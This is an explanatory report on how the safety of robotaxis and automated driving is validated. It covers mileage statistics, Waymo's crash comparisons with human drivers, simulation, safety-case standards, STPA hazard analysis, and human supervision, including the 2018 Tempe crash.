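Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a general version in ISO 21448, an international safety standard. This version sets the test distance at −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and α is the accepted risk of passing a system that has that rate. If the car behaves hazardously before it completes the distance, engineers may have to modify it and start a new test.

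US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance a system would have to drive without a death, about 273 million miles. The required distance rises to about 430 million miles if there is one death and about 570 million if there are two. It also rises as human drivers get safer. At the rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), a system would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

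Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, popularized this argument in 2016. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Developers therefore could not rely on test driving alone to prove their cars safe before release.

Fleets are now larger than the one in that example. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million driverless miles in the company's first four cities by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That total had reached 262.7 million by June 2026, an increase of about 3.5 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would drive 273 million miles in a year and a half. But Waymo collected this evidence while running a taxi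 service, so it came too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

### Which outcomes the mileage can settle

Waymo publishes crash data for 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) gives September 2020 as the start of the count. The table lists how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a single event to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The human death rate is national, and the other human rates are Waymo's benchmarks for the areas where it operates.

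| Outcome | Human rate | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 273 million |

Data from a fleet that has had some crashes can still show a large difference from human drivers. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, a gap far too large to be chance.

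The question of deaths is still open. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, although they did not appear to be at fault. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes a collision in San Francisco involving at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo car, and the death of a motorcyclist who hit a Waymo car in Arizona. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates both to 2025. A pedestrian also died in a crash involving a Waymo car in Dallas in August 2026, outside the period and areas Waymo's data cover.

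A fair comparison has to include these crashes, because human benchmarks also count every vehicle involved, whoever was at fault. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives figures that imply human drivers in four urban areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. If the San Francisco and Arizona crashes are the only ones in its data, the chance of so few at the human rate is about 6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Waymo also considers its mileage too low to test deaths separately.

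### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires, and takes human crashes and mileage from state records for the same counties. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, most recently *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The figures for 271.3 million miles are the company's own update.

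Teoh and colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They read reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. From these 64, they calculated a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The study is a preprint and uses mileage figures from Waymo.

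Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles in four cities.

| Who made the comparison | Waymo miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 77–85% |
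| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Crash worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Nonfatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% | Statistically significant |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% | Statistically significant |

The intervals in Waymo's rows follow from its crash counts and ignore any uncertainty in the benchmark, so the true uncertainty is greater.

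The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 they would have had at the human rate. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 at the human rate, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers appear to cause most of them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied the more severe rear-end crashes of several operators and found that driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

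Smaller samples leave some questions open. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human drivers, but the interval runs from 65 percent less to 3 percent more. They had only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so the interval for those includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Waymo's larger count shows 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

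### Disputes over the benchmark

The average human driver is an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Modern safety features in Waymo's cars explain little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers, because Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims even when compared with drivers of recent car models.

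The location of the human drivers matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below its benchmark but only 47 percent below Teoh and colleagues'. The 47 percent is probably too low, because their area includes Oakland and suburbs where Waymo's cars did not drive, and Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people might not report to the police. But the gap shows how much the 90 percent depends on Waymo's choices, which others can check using the data Waymo publishes.

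Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82 to 74 percent. The true correction may differ between cities. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its reductions slightly.

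Raw counts of robotaxi crashes are a poor guide to safety because companies have to report many minor ones. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as its fleet grew, but the number per mile fell. Part of that fall may be due to a federal rule change in June 2025 that raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, which reduces the number of people a crash can injure. Among crashes of similar severity, driverless cars' crashes injure someone less often than human drivers' crashes, and Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of that difference. Empty cars do not explain why Waymo's cars crash less often. Airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is the same as its reduction in injury crashes.

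The comparisons are weak evidence of safety on roads and in conditions outside the sample. They exclude freeways, so they cannot show whether Waymo's cars drive safely through freeway work zones, where a series of errors preceded California's ban. The cities in Waymo's data also get little snow. The comparisons do not adjust for time of day, because public records of human mileage do not include it.

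Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software, so a dangerous new release might not show up in the average. The company replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the data would make each result less certain. Both points are correct, but a regulator needs to know about the version on the road now. At 3.5 million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet has two or three injury crashes a week. If a new release doubled that rate, four weeks of fleet-wide driving would give only about a three-in-four chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent level. The release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses caused no collisions, so it would not have changed the crash rate.

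### Evidence on other operators

The public data don't include enough information to calculate a crash rate for US operators other than Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 crashes worth reporting to the police for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all the remaining companies, including crashes that happened while a human was supervising. Without the distance driven, these counts don't show how safe the cars were.

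Jang compared the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up smaller shares of the crashes involving driverless cars. But a fleet could have the same mix and crash ten times as often. The result is also weak evidence about companies operating today, since nearly all the driverless crashes involved Waymo or Cruise, and Cruise has closed its robotaxi service. The language model Jang used to classify the crash reports identified the crash type correctly only 74 percent of the time, though these errors would not explain the finding on single-vehicle crashes.

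Waymo's record cannot replace the missing data, because another company's cars have different sensors and software and drive on different streets. The simplest way to get that data would be for NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

### Harm without a crash

A fleet can cause serious trouble without adding to its crash rate. The long stops and the delayed ambulance in the San Francisco blackout do not count as crashes. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes to which its car may have contributed without touching another vehicle or person. That exclusion is consistent with police data on human drivers, but a car that stops in an odd place could plausibly contribute to such a crash. Yarin and Anand, who both build safety products, add in *Why Crash Rate Only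 Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger even if the car hits nothing.

Mileage also gives a false sense of certainty about mass stoppages. A software fault or power cut that stops 800 cars is one event, so the sample should be counted in days rather than miles. At Waymo's recent pace, a fleet would drive about 500 million miles in 1,000 days. With no mass stoppage in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000 a day, or about one stoppage a year. To show that such stoppages happen less than once in ten years, a company would need 30 years without one, and adding cars would not shorten the wait.

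Operating in more cities can provide evidence faster about failures with local causes. Each day of operation in 15 cities provides 15 city-days of evidence about power cuts, as long as the cuts are independent, but only one day of evidence about faults in a cloud service that all the cities share.

Even days may be too generous a measure if the fleet stops only during large disruptions. Suppose a fleet gets through five major blackouts without a mass stoppage. With 95 percent confidence, the probability of a stoppage in the next one could still be as high as

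1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45 percent

The company would need 59 blackouts without a stoppage to bring that limit below 5 percent. A clean record with a small fleet is also weak evidence of how a larger one will perform, as the backlog of confirmation requests in San Francisco showed.

### What simulation and scenario tests add

Simulation can repeat a rare situation thousands of times, with no risk to anyone. Suppose engineers list the situations that can lead to a crash. The crash rate per mile is then

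R = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + u

Here f₁ is how often the first situation arises per mile, p₁ is the probability that the car crashes in that situation, and u is the crash rate from situations not on the list.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 miles. If the car handles 30,000 simulated versions of this situation without a crash, the rule of three puts the probability of a crash each time it occurs below 1 in 10,000, which is at most one such crash per 100 million miles. To establish the same limit on the road, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without such a crash.

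This saving depends on how realistic the simulation is. If the simulated pedestrians walk more slowly than real ones, or the simulated cameras never face a low sun, the true probability of a crash may be much higher than the simulated one. The runs also have to vary as real encounters do, because 30,000 nearly identical runs provide little more evidence than one. Engineers can partly check the simulation's realism by repeating some runs with a real car on a test track.

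Simulation can also provide evidence on deaths before a system has driven enough miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulations and include only crashes that humans had, so they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

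Scenario tests are especially useful for checking software updates. Once engineers have a test for a stopped school bus or a junction where the traffic lights are out, they can repeat it before every release. They can also simulate a citywide power cut with 4,000 cars and too few remote assistants, which lets them learn from many more disruptions than occur in real life.

The length of the list does not show how large u is. A car that passes 10,000 known scenarios may fail in one that nobody thought of, such as a traffic break on a freeway. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* stresses that a distance target is valid only if the test covers both known and unknown hazards well enough, so engineers have to justify their choice of routes as well as the distance.

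Ordinary driving gives some indication of how much is missing. Suppose engineers record 10,000 difficult situations in the order the cars meet them, sort them by kind, and find 40 kinds that occurred exactly once. A statistical method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the probability that the next difficult situation will be of a new kind as

40/10,000 = 0.4 percent

If each car meets a difficult situation every 100 miles, it will meet one of a new kind about every 25,000 miles. A fleet driving 3.5 million miles in a week would meet about 140 new kinds. Most might be harmless, and the number depends on how finely engineers divide situations into kinds. The estimate applies only to driving like that in the sample, so it would be of little use for a new city or the first hour after an earthquake.

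## What must a safety case for such a system show?

A fleet experiences too few citywide blackouts for its record to prove much about how it will handle the next one, and simulation covers only situations that engineers have thought of. A safety case combines such partial evidence into one written argument. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. Some laws require developers to have a safety case.

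The claim is the statement the developer must support. The context specifies where, when and with which equipment the claim applies. The argument divides the claim into smaller claims until evidence, such as test results or road data, can support each one directly. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proof, and listing them lets other people check them. During an incident on the Cambrian line in Wales, signallers' checks relied on the false assumption that their terminal showed the speed limits in force.

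The word "acceptably" also needs a definition. Koopman (2024) calls a system acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. By that definition, a fleet that keeps blocking fire engines is not acceptable, even if its injury rate is low.

### A case for a district without traffic signals

A robotaxi company might claim that its fleet remains acceptably safe when traffic signals fail across a district. The claim might cover 800 cars and a power cut of up to eight hours, with no earthquake or flood at the same time. The company could define "acceptably safe" by three limits: its cars injure no more people per mile than human drivers do in the same conditions, no car stays stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, and no car delays an emergency vehicle by more than one minute.

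The argument then needs five smaller claims, all of which must be true. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Part | Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle behaviour | Each car recognises a dark signal and enters the junction only when it can clear it | Simulation, track tests, past crossings | Most other drivers take turns |
| Remote assistance | Assistants answer 99 percent of requests within 30 seconds | A load test that imitates 800 cars | Requests stay below the tested rate |
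| Communications | Cars and the control centre can exchange messages throughout | Battery life of mobile masts, tests on a second network | The masts keep working |
| Suspension of service | The company stops new trips within 10 minutes and clears its cars from traffic lanes within an hour | Timed drills, agreements on parking places | Staff notice the outage and the routes are open |
| Emergency access | The company moves a blocking car within a minute of a call | Exercises with fire crews, hotline records | Crews can reach the company |

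Waymo's record in San Francisco in December 2025 would have contradicted at least two of these claims. The company took almost six hours to suspend service, and one call to its emergency hotline lasted 53 minutes.

### Finding the weakest link

Suppose engineers have 99 percent confidence in the claim about vehicle behaviour, 90 percent in communications and 95 percent in each of the other three. Confidence in the whole claim cannot exceed 90 percent, the figure for the weakest part. If the doubts never overlap, it falls to

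1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 74 percent

The five figures average about 95 percent, which makes the case look much stronger than it is. A single score for a whole safety case has the same problem. PlusAI, which develops self-driving software for trucks, reported "Safety Case Readiness" of 93.4 percent for the first half of 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. An outsider cannot tell from that figure whether the remaining 6.6 percent is routine paperwork or a claim that the others depend on.

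In San Francisco, the shortage of remote assistance did the most damage. Waymo's new way of marking blacked-out regions reduces the assistants' workload. Communications is now the most serious weakness, because three of the other claims rely on it. The mark and the order to suspend service both have to reach the cars, and the company cannot move a blocking car remotely without a connection. If the mobile masts' batteries last four hours and the power cut lasts eight, all four claims could fail halfway through.

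The company could rewrite the argument so that it relies on rules stored in each car instead of a connection. The claim about vehicle behaviour would then need much stronger evidence. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings of dark signals in the San Francisco blackout ended in a collision, by the rule of three the collision rate could still be as high as 3/7,000 (at 95% confidence), or about three collisions in another blackout of the same size. Remote assistants also confirmed some of the crossings, so those crossings are weak evidence for cars that cross alone.

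### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as when a brake computer stops responding. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level, and higher levels require stricter development. The standard also requires evidence from tests of individual software units.

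A car can cause harm even when every part works. ISO 26262 does not address this, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), but ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), does. It covers hazards from an inadequate specification, such as a rule that tells a car to continue slowly when it detects a flood, and from inadequate performance, such as sensors that cannot detect heavy smoke. According to the same ISO source, the draft of the next edition also covers remote assistance that can lead to a hazard, but excludes cybersecurity and the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

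UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), sets requirements for the safety case itself. It allows developers to include infrastructure, services and support processes, so a case can cover the remote assistance centre as well as the car. A case can also cover a team of vehicles. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and leaves out human drivers' vigilance and most details of cybersecurity. UL calls its requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient.

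ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers errors by AI inside a vehicle, including the effects of outside AI on the vehicle. It does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, so it does not apply to the design of a learned signal controller or dispatch system. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

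The University of York publishes two methods for building a safety case. AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component. Engineers set its safety requirements, then justify the training data, the training process, the test results and how they integrate the component into the larger system. For a network that recognises dark signals, they would have to show that the data include enough examples of unlit lamps at night, in rain and behind trees. SACE covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings, including what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. Neither method specifies how much evidence is enough. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes safety cases for neural networks under distribution shift as an open research problem.

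### Rail and aviation

The rail industry has more experience with safety cases. The European standard EN 50126 covers a system's whole life, EN 50716 covers its software, and EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling. EN 50129 separates the case for a product from the case for using it at a particular site. For the site case, engineers have to show that every condition attached to the product still holds. The Cambrian failure shows why this is needed, since the supplier had based much of its safety documentation on another line.

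Aviation software is usually traced back to written requirements. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully in such requirements. It therefore wants evidence on the training data, the model's robustness and its performance after release. The amount of evidence should match the risk, so a tool may need no separate approval if someone independently verifies all its outputs.

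In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's draft concept paper of June 2026 adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on operations with nobody present. EASA's documents could eventually shape approval of machine-learned air traffic tools, but they are not yet binding.

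Most of the vehicle standards are also changing. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the training company Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028 as the expected date for the third edition of ISO 26262. It lists the validation of machine learning and the completeness of test scenarios among the gaps the committees must address.

| Standard or guidance | Current version | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
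| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Comments on a working draft of Part 1 closed on 3 March |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Study of a working draft began on 3 July |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Listed as the latest edition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | ISO marked it for revision on 10 February |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First edition, 2025 | Marked for revision since December 2025 |
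| AMLAS and SACE | 2021 and 2022 | Voluntary guidance |
| EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 | 2017, 2018 and 2023 | In use |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposal of November 2025 | Not yet final in September |

### Unsafe actions without broken parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) helps engineers find hazards that the safety case has to cover. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for systems in which accidents can happen even when every component works. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. They then work out when each command would be dangerous and why a controller might give it anyway.

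Suppose a street crosses a railway just before a traffic signal. Eight waiting cars fit between the tracks and the signal, so a ninth would stand on the tracks. The signal controller can give this street a green light, and that command can be unsafe in four ways.

| Form of unsafe action | Example at the railway crossing |
|---|---|
| Missing | The street gets no green while a car stands on the tracks and a train is coming |
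| Given when it is dangerous | The street gets a green although the road ahead is full, which draws more cars onto the tracks |
| Wrong timing | The green comes too late for the ninth car to leave |
| Wrong duration | The green ends before the ninth car has moved |

In the late-green case, the railway sends a warning 30 seconds before the train arrives. The controller first finishes a 15-second crossing time for pedestrians, then needs 5 seconds to change the lights, so the green starts 20 seconds after the warning. If each driver sets off 1.5 seconds after the one in front, the ninth car starts to move 12 seconds into the green, which is 32 seconds after the warning and 2 seconds after the train arrives.

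The detectors, lamps and controller have all worked to specification, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. If the ninth car needs another 4 seconds to get off the tracks, the green has to start at least 16 seconds before the train arrives. Engineers can set a safety requirement that the green start within 14 seconds of the warning. They could meet this requirement by shortening the pedestrian phase, if people still have time to cross, or replace it with a requirement that the warning come at least 36 seconds before the train.

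The next step is to find out why the controller might break the requirement. For example, the link to the railway may be down, or the coils may not extend far enough to detect a queue on the tracks. Engineers can then monitor for those causes. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that used STPA to design monitors for data, networks and functions.

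STPA does not estimate how likely an unsafe action is, so engineers need other evidence to decide which hazards matter most. Its results also depend on what engineers include in the diagram. If they leave out the navigation apps that send extra drivers to the crossing, they will probably miss the hazard those apps create.

### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually expect the system to be safe, and they may stop looking for evidence once they have enough to support that view. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

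One remedy is to record reasons for doubt, called defeaters, alongside the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes this as part of Assurance 2.0, an approach that calls for more rigorous and continuous assurance. In the blackout case, one defeater is that the load test used requests from ordinary junctions, which assistants can judge faster than dark ones. The company would have to repeat the test with realistic requests or record the doubt as unresolved. This works best if a separate team searches for defeaters, since the people who write the safety case are likely to choose ones they can answer.

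### Assessment paid for by the developer

An outside assessor can reduce this bias, but the developer often chooses and pays the assessor. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, hired the engineering firm Edge Case in early 2026 to review its safety case. After three months, the firm concluded that the case was well structured, broadly in line with industry practice and actively maintained. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that the companies consider this one of the first independent reviews of an entire safety case.

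Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Both companies say he played no part in the review, and Edge Case says it alone chose which claims to examine. The review is still useful because outsiders with broad access to the evidence can find errors the authors missed. But a shared director weakens any claim to independence, and a well-maintained document does not prove the trucks are safe.

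Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole case but only a sample of its claims. Suppose an assessor checks a random 50 of a case's 500 claims. If ten claims have poor evidence, the assessor has about a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. If only one does, the chance of missing it is 90 percent. Assessors should therefore check every claim whose failure would defeat the whole case, and sample the rest. A regulator could also appoint the assessor and recover the cost through a fee, so that the assessor would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

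### Software updates

A safety case describes a particular version of the software. After the August 2025 update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, evidence from earlier versions no longer supported a claim about how the cars behave around school buses. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* points out that ISO 26262 has no set process for recertifying safety claims after such an update. A United Nations regulation on managing software updates only partly fills this gap.

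Engineers can label each piece of evidence with the software version it came from and repeat the tests that an update may affect. This works well when they change one rule, but retraining a large neural network can alter its behaviour in situations that seem unrelated to the change. Engineers may then have to repeat nearly all the tests.

Miles driven with the old version still provide some evidence about the new version's safety. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a conservative statistical framework for using them. In a simple cautious calculation, engineers who are 90 percent sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one would treat the other 10 percent as the probability that it misses the safety target. The old miles alone could then never give more than 90 percent confidence that the new version meets the target, and engineers would need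 new evidence to raise that figure.

### Safety performance indicators

Live data can also show that a claim in the safety case has become false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, each of which compares a measurement with a threshold and ties the result to a claim. For the claim about remote assistance, the indicator could be the share of requests answered within 30 seconds. If that share falls below 99 percent, the claim is false and the company has to act.

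That indicator gives a warning only once cars are waiting. Measuring how busy the assistants are could give an earlier one. Suppose the assistants can answer 93 requests a minute, as in the earlier backlog example. If requests start at 20 a minute and rise by one every minute, they pass 75 after 55 minutes and 93 after 73 minutes. A warning at 75 requests a minute would therefore give the company 18 minutes to reduce the fleet before a backlog forms.

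Some claims cannot be measured directly. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot count the pedestrians it has failed to detect. Engineers therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement between several networks, darkness or bad weather. These can indicate poor detection in general but may not reveal a particular error.

Researchers also want to update the confidence in an argument while the system runs. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes one way to do this. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In a common version, r observations that support the claim and s that contradict it give

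belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

After 98 prompt answers and no late ones, belief that assistants will answer promptly is 0.98. If 50 late answers follow, belief falls to 0.65 and disbelief rises to 0.33. But the calculation gives old and new observations equal weight, so a sudden failure could barely lower belief after a long good record. If 9,800 prompt answers had come first, 50 late ones would leave belief above 0.99. A company should therefore suspend service when an indicator crosses its threshold, even if overall confidence is still high.

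### One case for the whole network

Several companies can each have a sound safety case while their fleets together create an unacceptable risk. In the earlier ambulance example, one fleet that blocks 1 in 100 junctions creates an 18 percent chance of a blockage on the route. If three such fleets block junctions independently, the chance rises to about 45 percent, even though each company keeps to the same limit.

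UL 4600 allows a case to cover infrastructure and teams of vehicles, but a company cannot vouch for a competitor's cars or a city's signals. The city could maintain a case for the district and link it to the companies' cases through written commitments. For example, the city might promise to report an outage within five minutes, and each company might promise to stop new trips within ten minutes of the report. Joint exercises would provide evidence that the city and the companies can keep these promises.

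The city would also have to divide the acceptable risk among the companies. To keep the ambulance's chance of meeting a blockage at 18 percent, three equal fleets could each block only about 1 in 300 junctions. If a fourth company started operating, each fleet's limit would fall to about 1 in 400, and the first three companies would have to revise their safety cases even if their cars had not changed.

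## Can people supervise decisions made in fractions of a second?

Many safety cases rely on people to correct the software's mistakes. This works only if the person can notice a mistake, understand it and act in time. The time available depends on the person's role. A safety driver sits in a test car and watches the road, ready to take over. A control-room operator oversees signals, trains or flights. The table compares both with remote assistants, who advise a car, and remote drivers, who control it.

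| Role | What the person can see | Time to act | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road itself | Often 1 to 4 seconds | Steering, brakes and speed |
| Remote assistant | Camera views and often the car's planned path | Seconds, or longer if the car has stopped somewhere safe | The car's information, route or proposed path |
| Remote driver | Delayed video | A few seconds at most, minus the delay | Steering, brakes and speed |
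| Control-room operator | Displays of queues, track sections or flights | Seconds for a conflict, minutes or hours for a plan | Signal plans, speed limits, routes and whether service continues |

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at over 40 mph with one safety driver on board. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction of the last six seconds before the crash.

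| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", losing her earlier positions with each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and withholds braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
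| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent hard braking after false alarms. During that second the safety driver was the main protection, but the system gave her no alert. It had alerted her about 19 minutes earlier, when it was disengaging for another reason, and she took control three seconds after that alert.

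The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. The safety driver was streaming a video on her phone, and had looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

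Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. Supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cabin. After the crash, Uber brought back the second crew member, turned the Volvo's braking system back on, and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

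### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

People's attention lapses when nothing happens for long periods. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so a safety driver had little reason to expect trouble on any one trip. A driver who stops watching also loses situational awareness, the understanding of what is nearby and where it is going. On looking up, the driver sees the road at once but needs longer to work out which objects matter.

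Over-trust makes both problems worse. The NTSB calls poor monitoring of an automated system "automation complacency". It typically develops when the system seldom fails, and people detect failures less well when they are rare. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship.

Better automation can improve safety less than its failure rate suggests, because supervisors may catch a smaller share of the remaining failures. Suppose a system fails once every 100 hours and its supervisor catches 90 percent of the failures. One failure goes uncaught every 1,000 hours. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable but the supervisor catches only half the failures, one goes uncaught every 2,000 hours, so the tenfold improvement in reliability only halves the rate of uncaught failures.

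### How long a takeover takes

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found mean takeover times of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. It also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The 2 to 4 seconds available in Tempe would therefore have been enough for many attentive drivers, but with little time to spare.

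The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because some drivers take far longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

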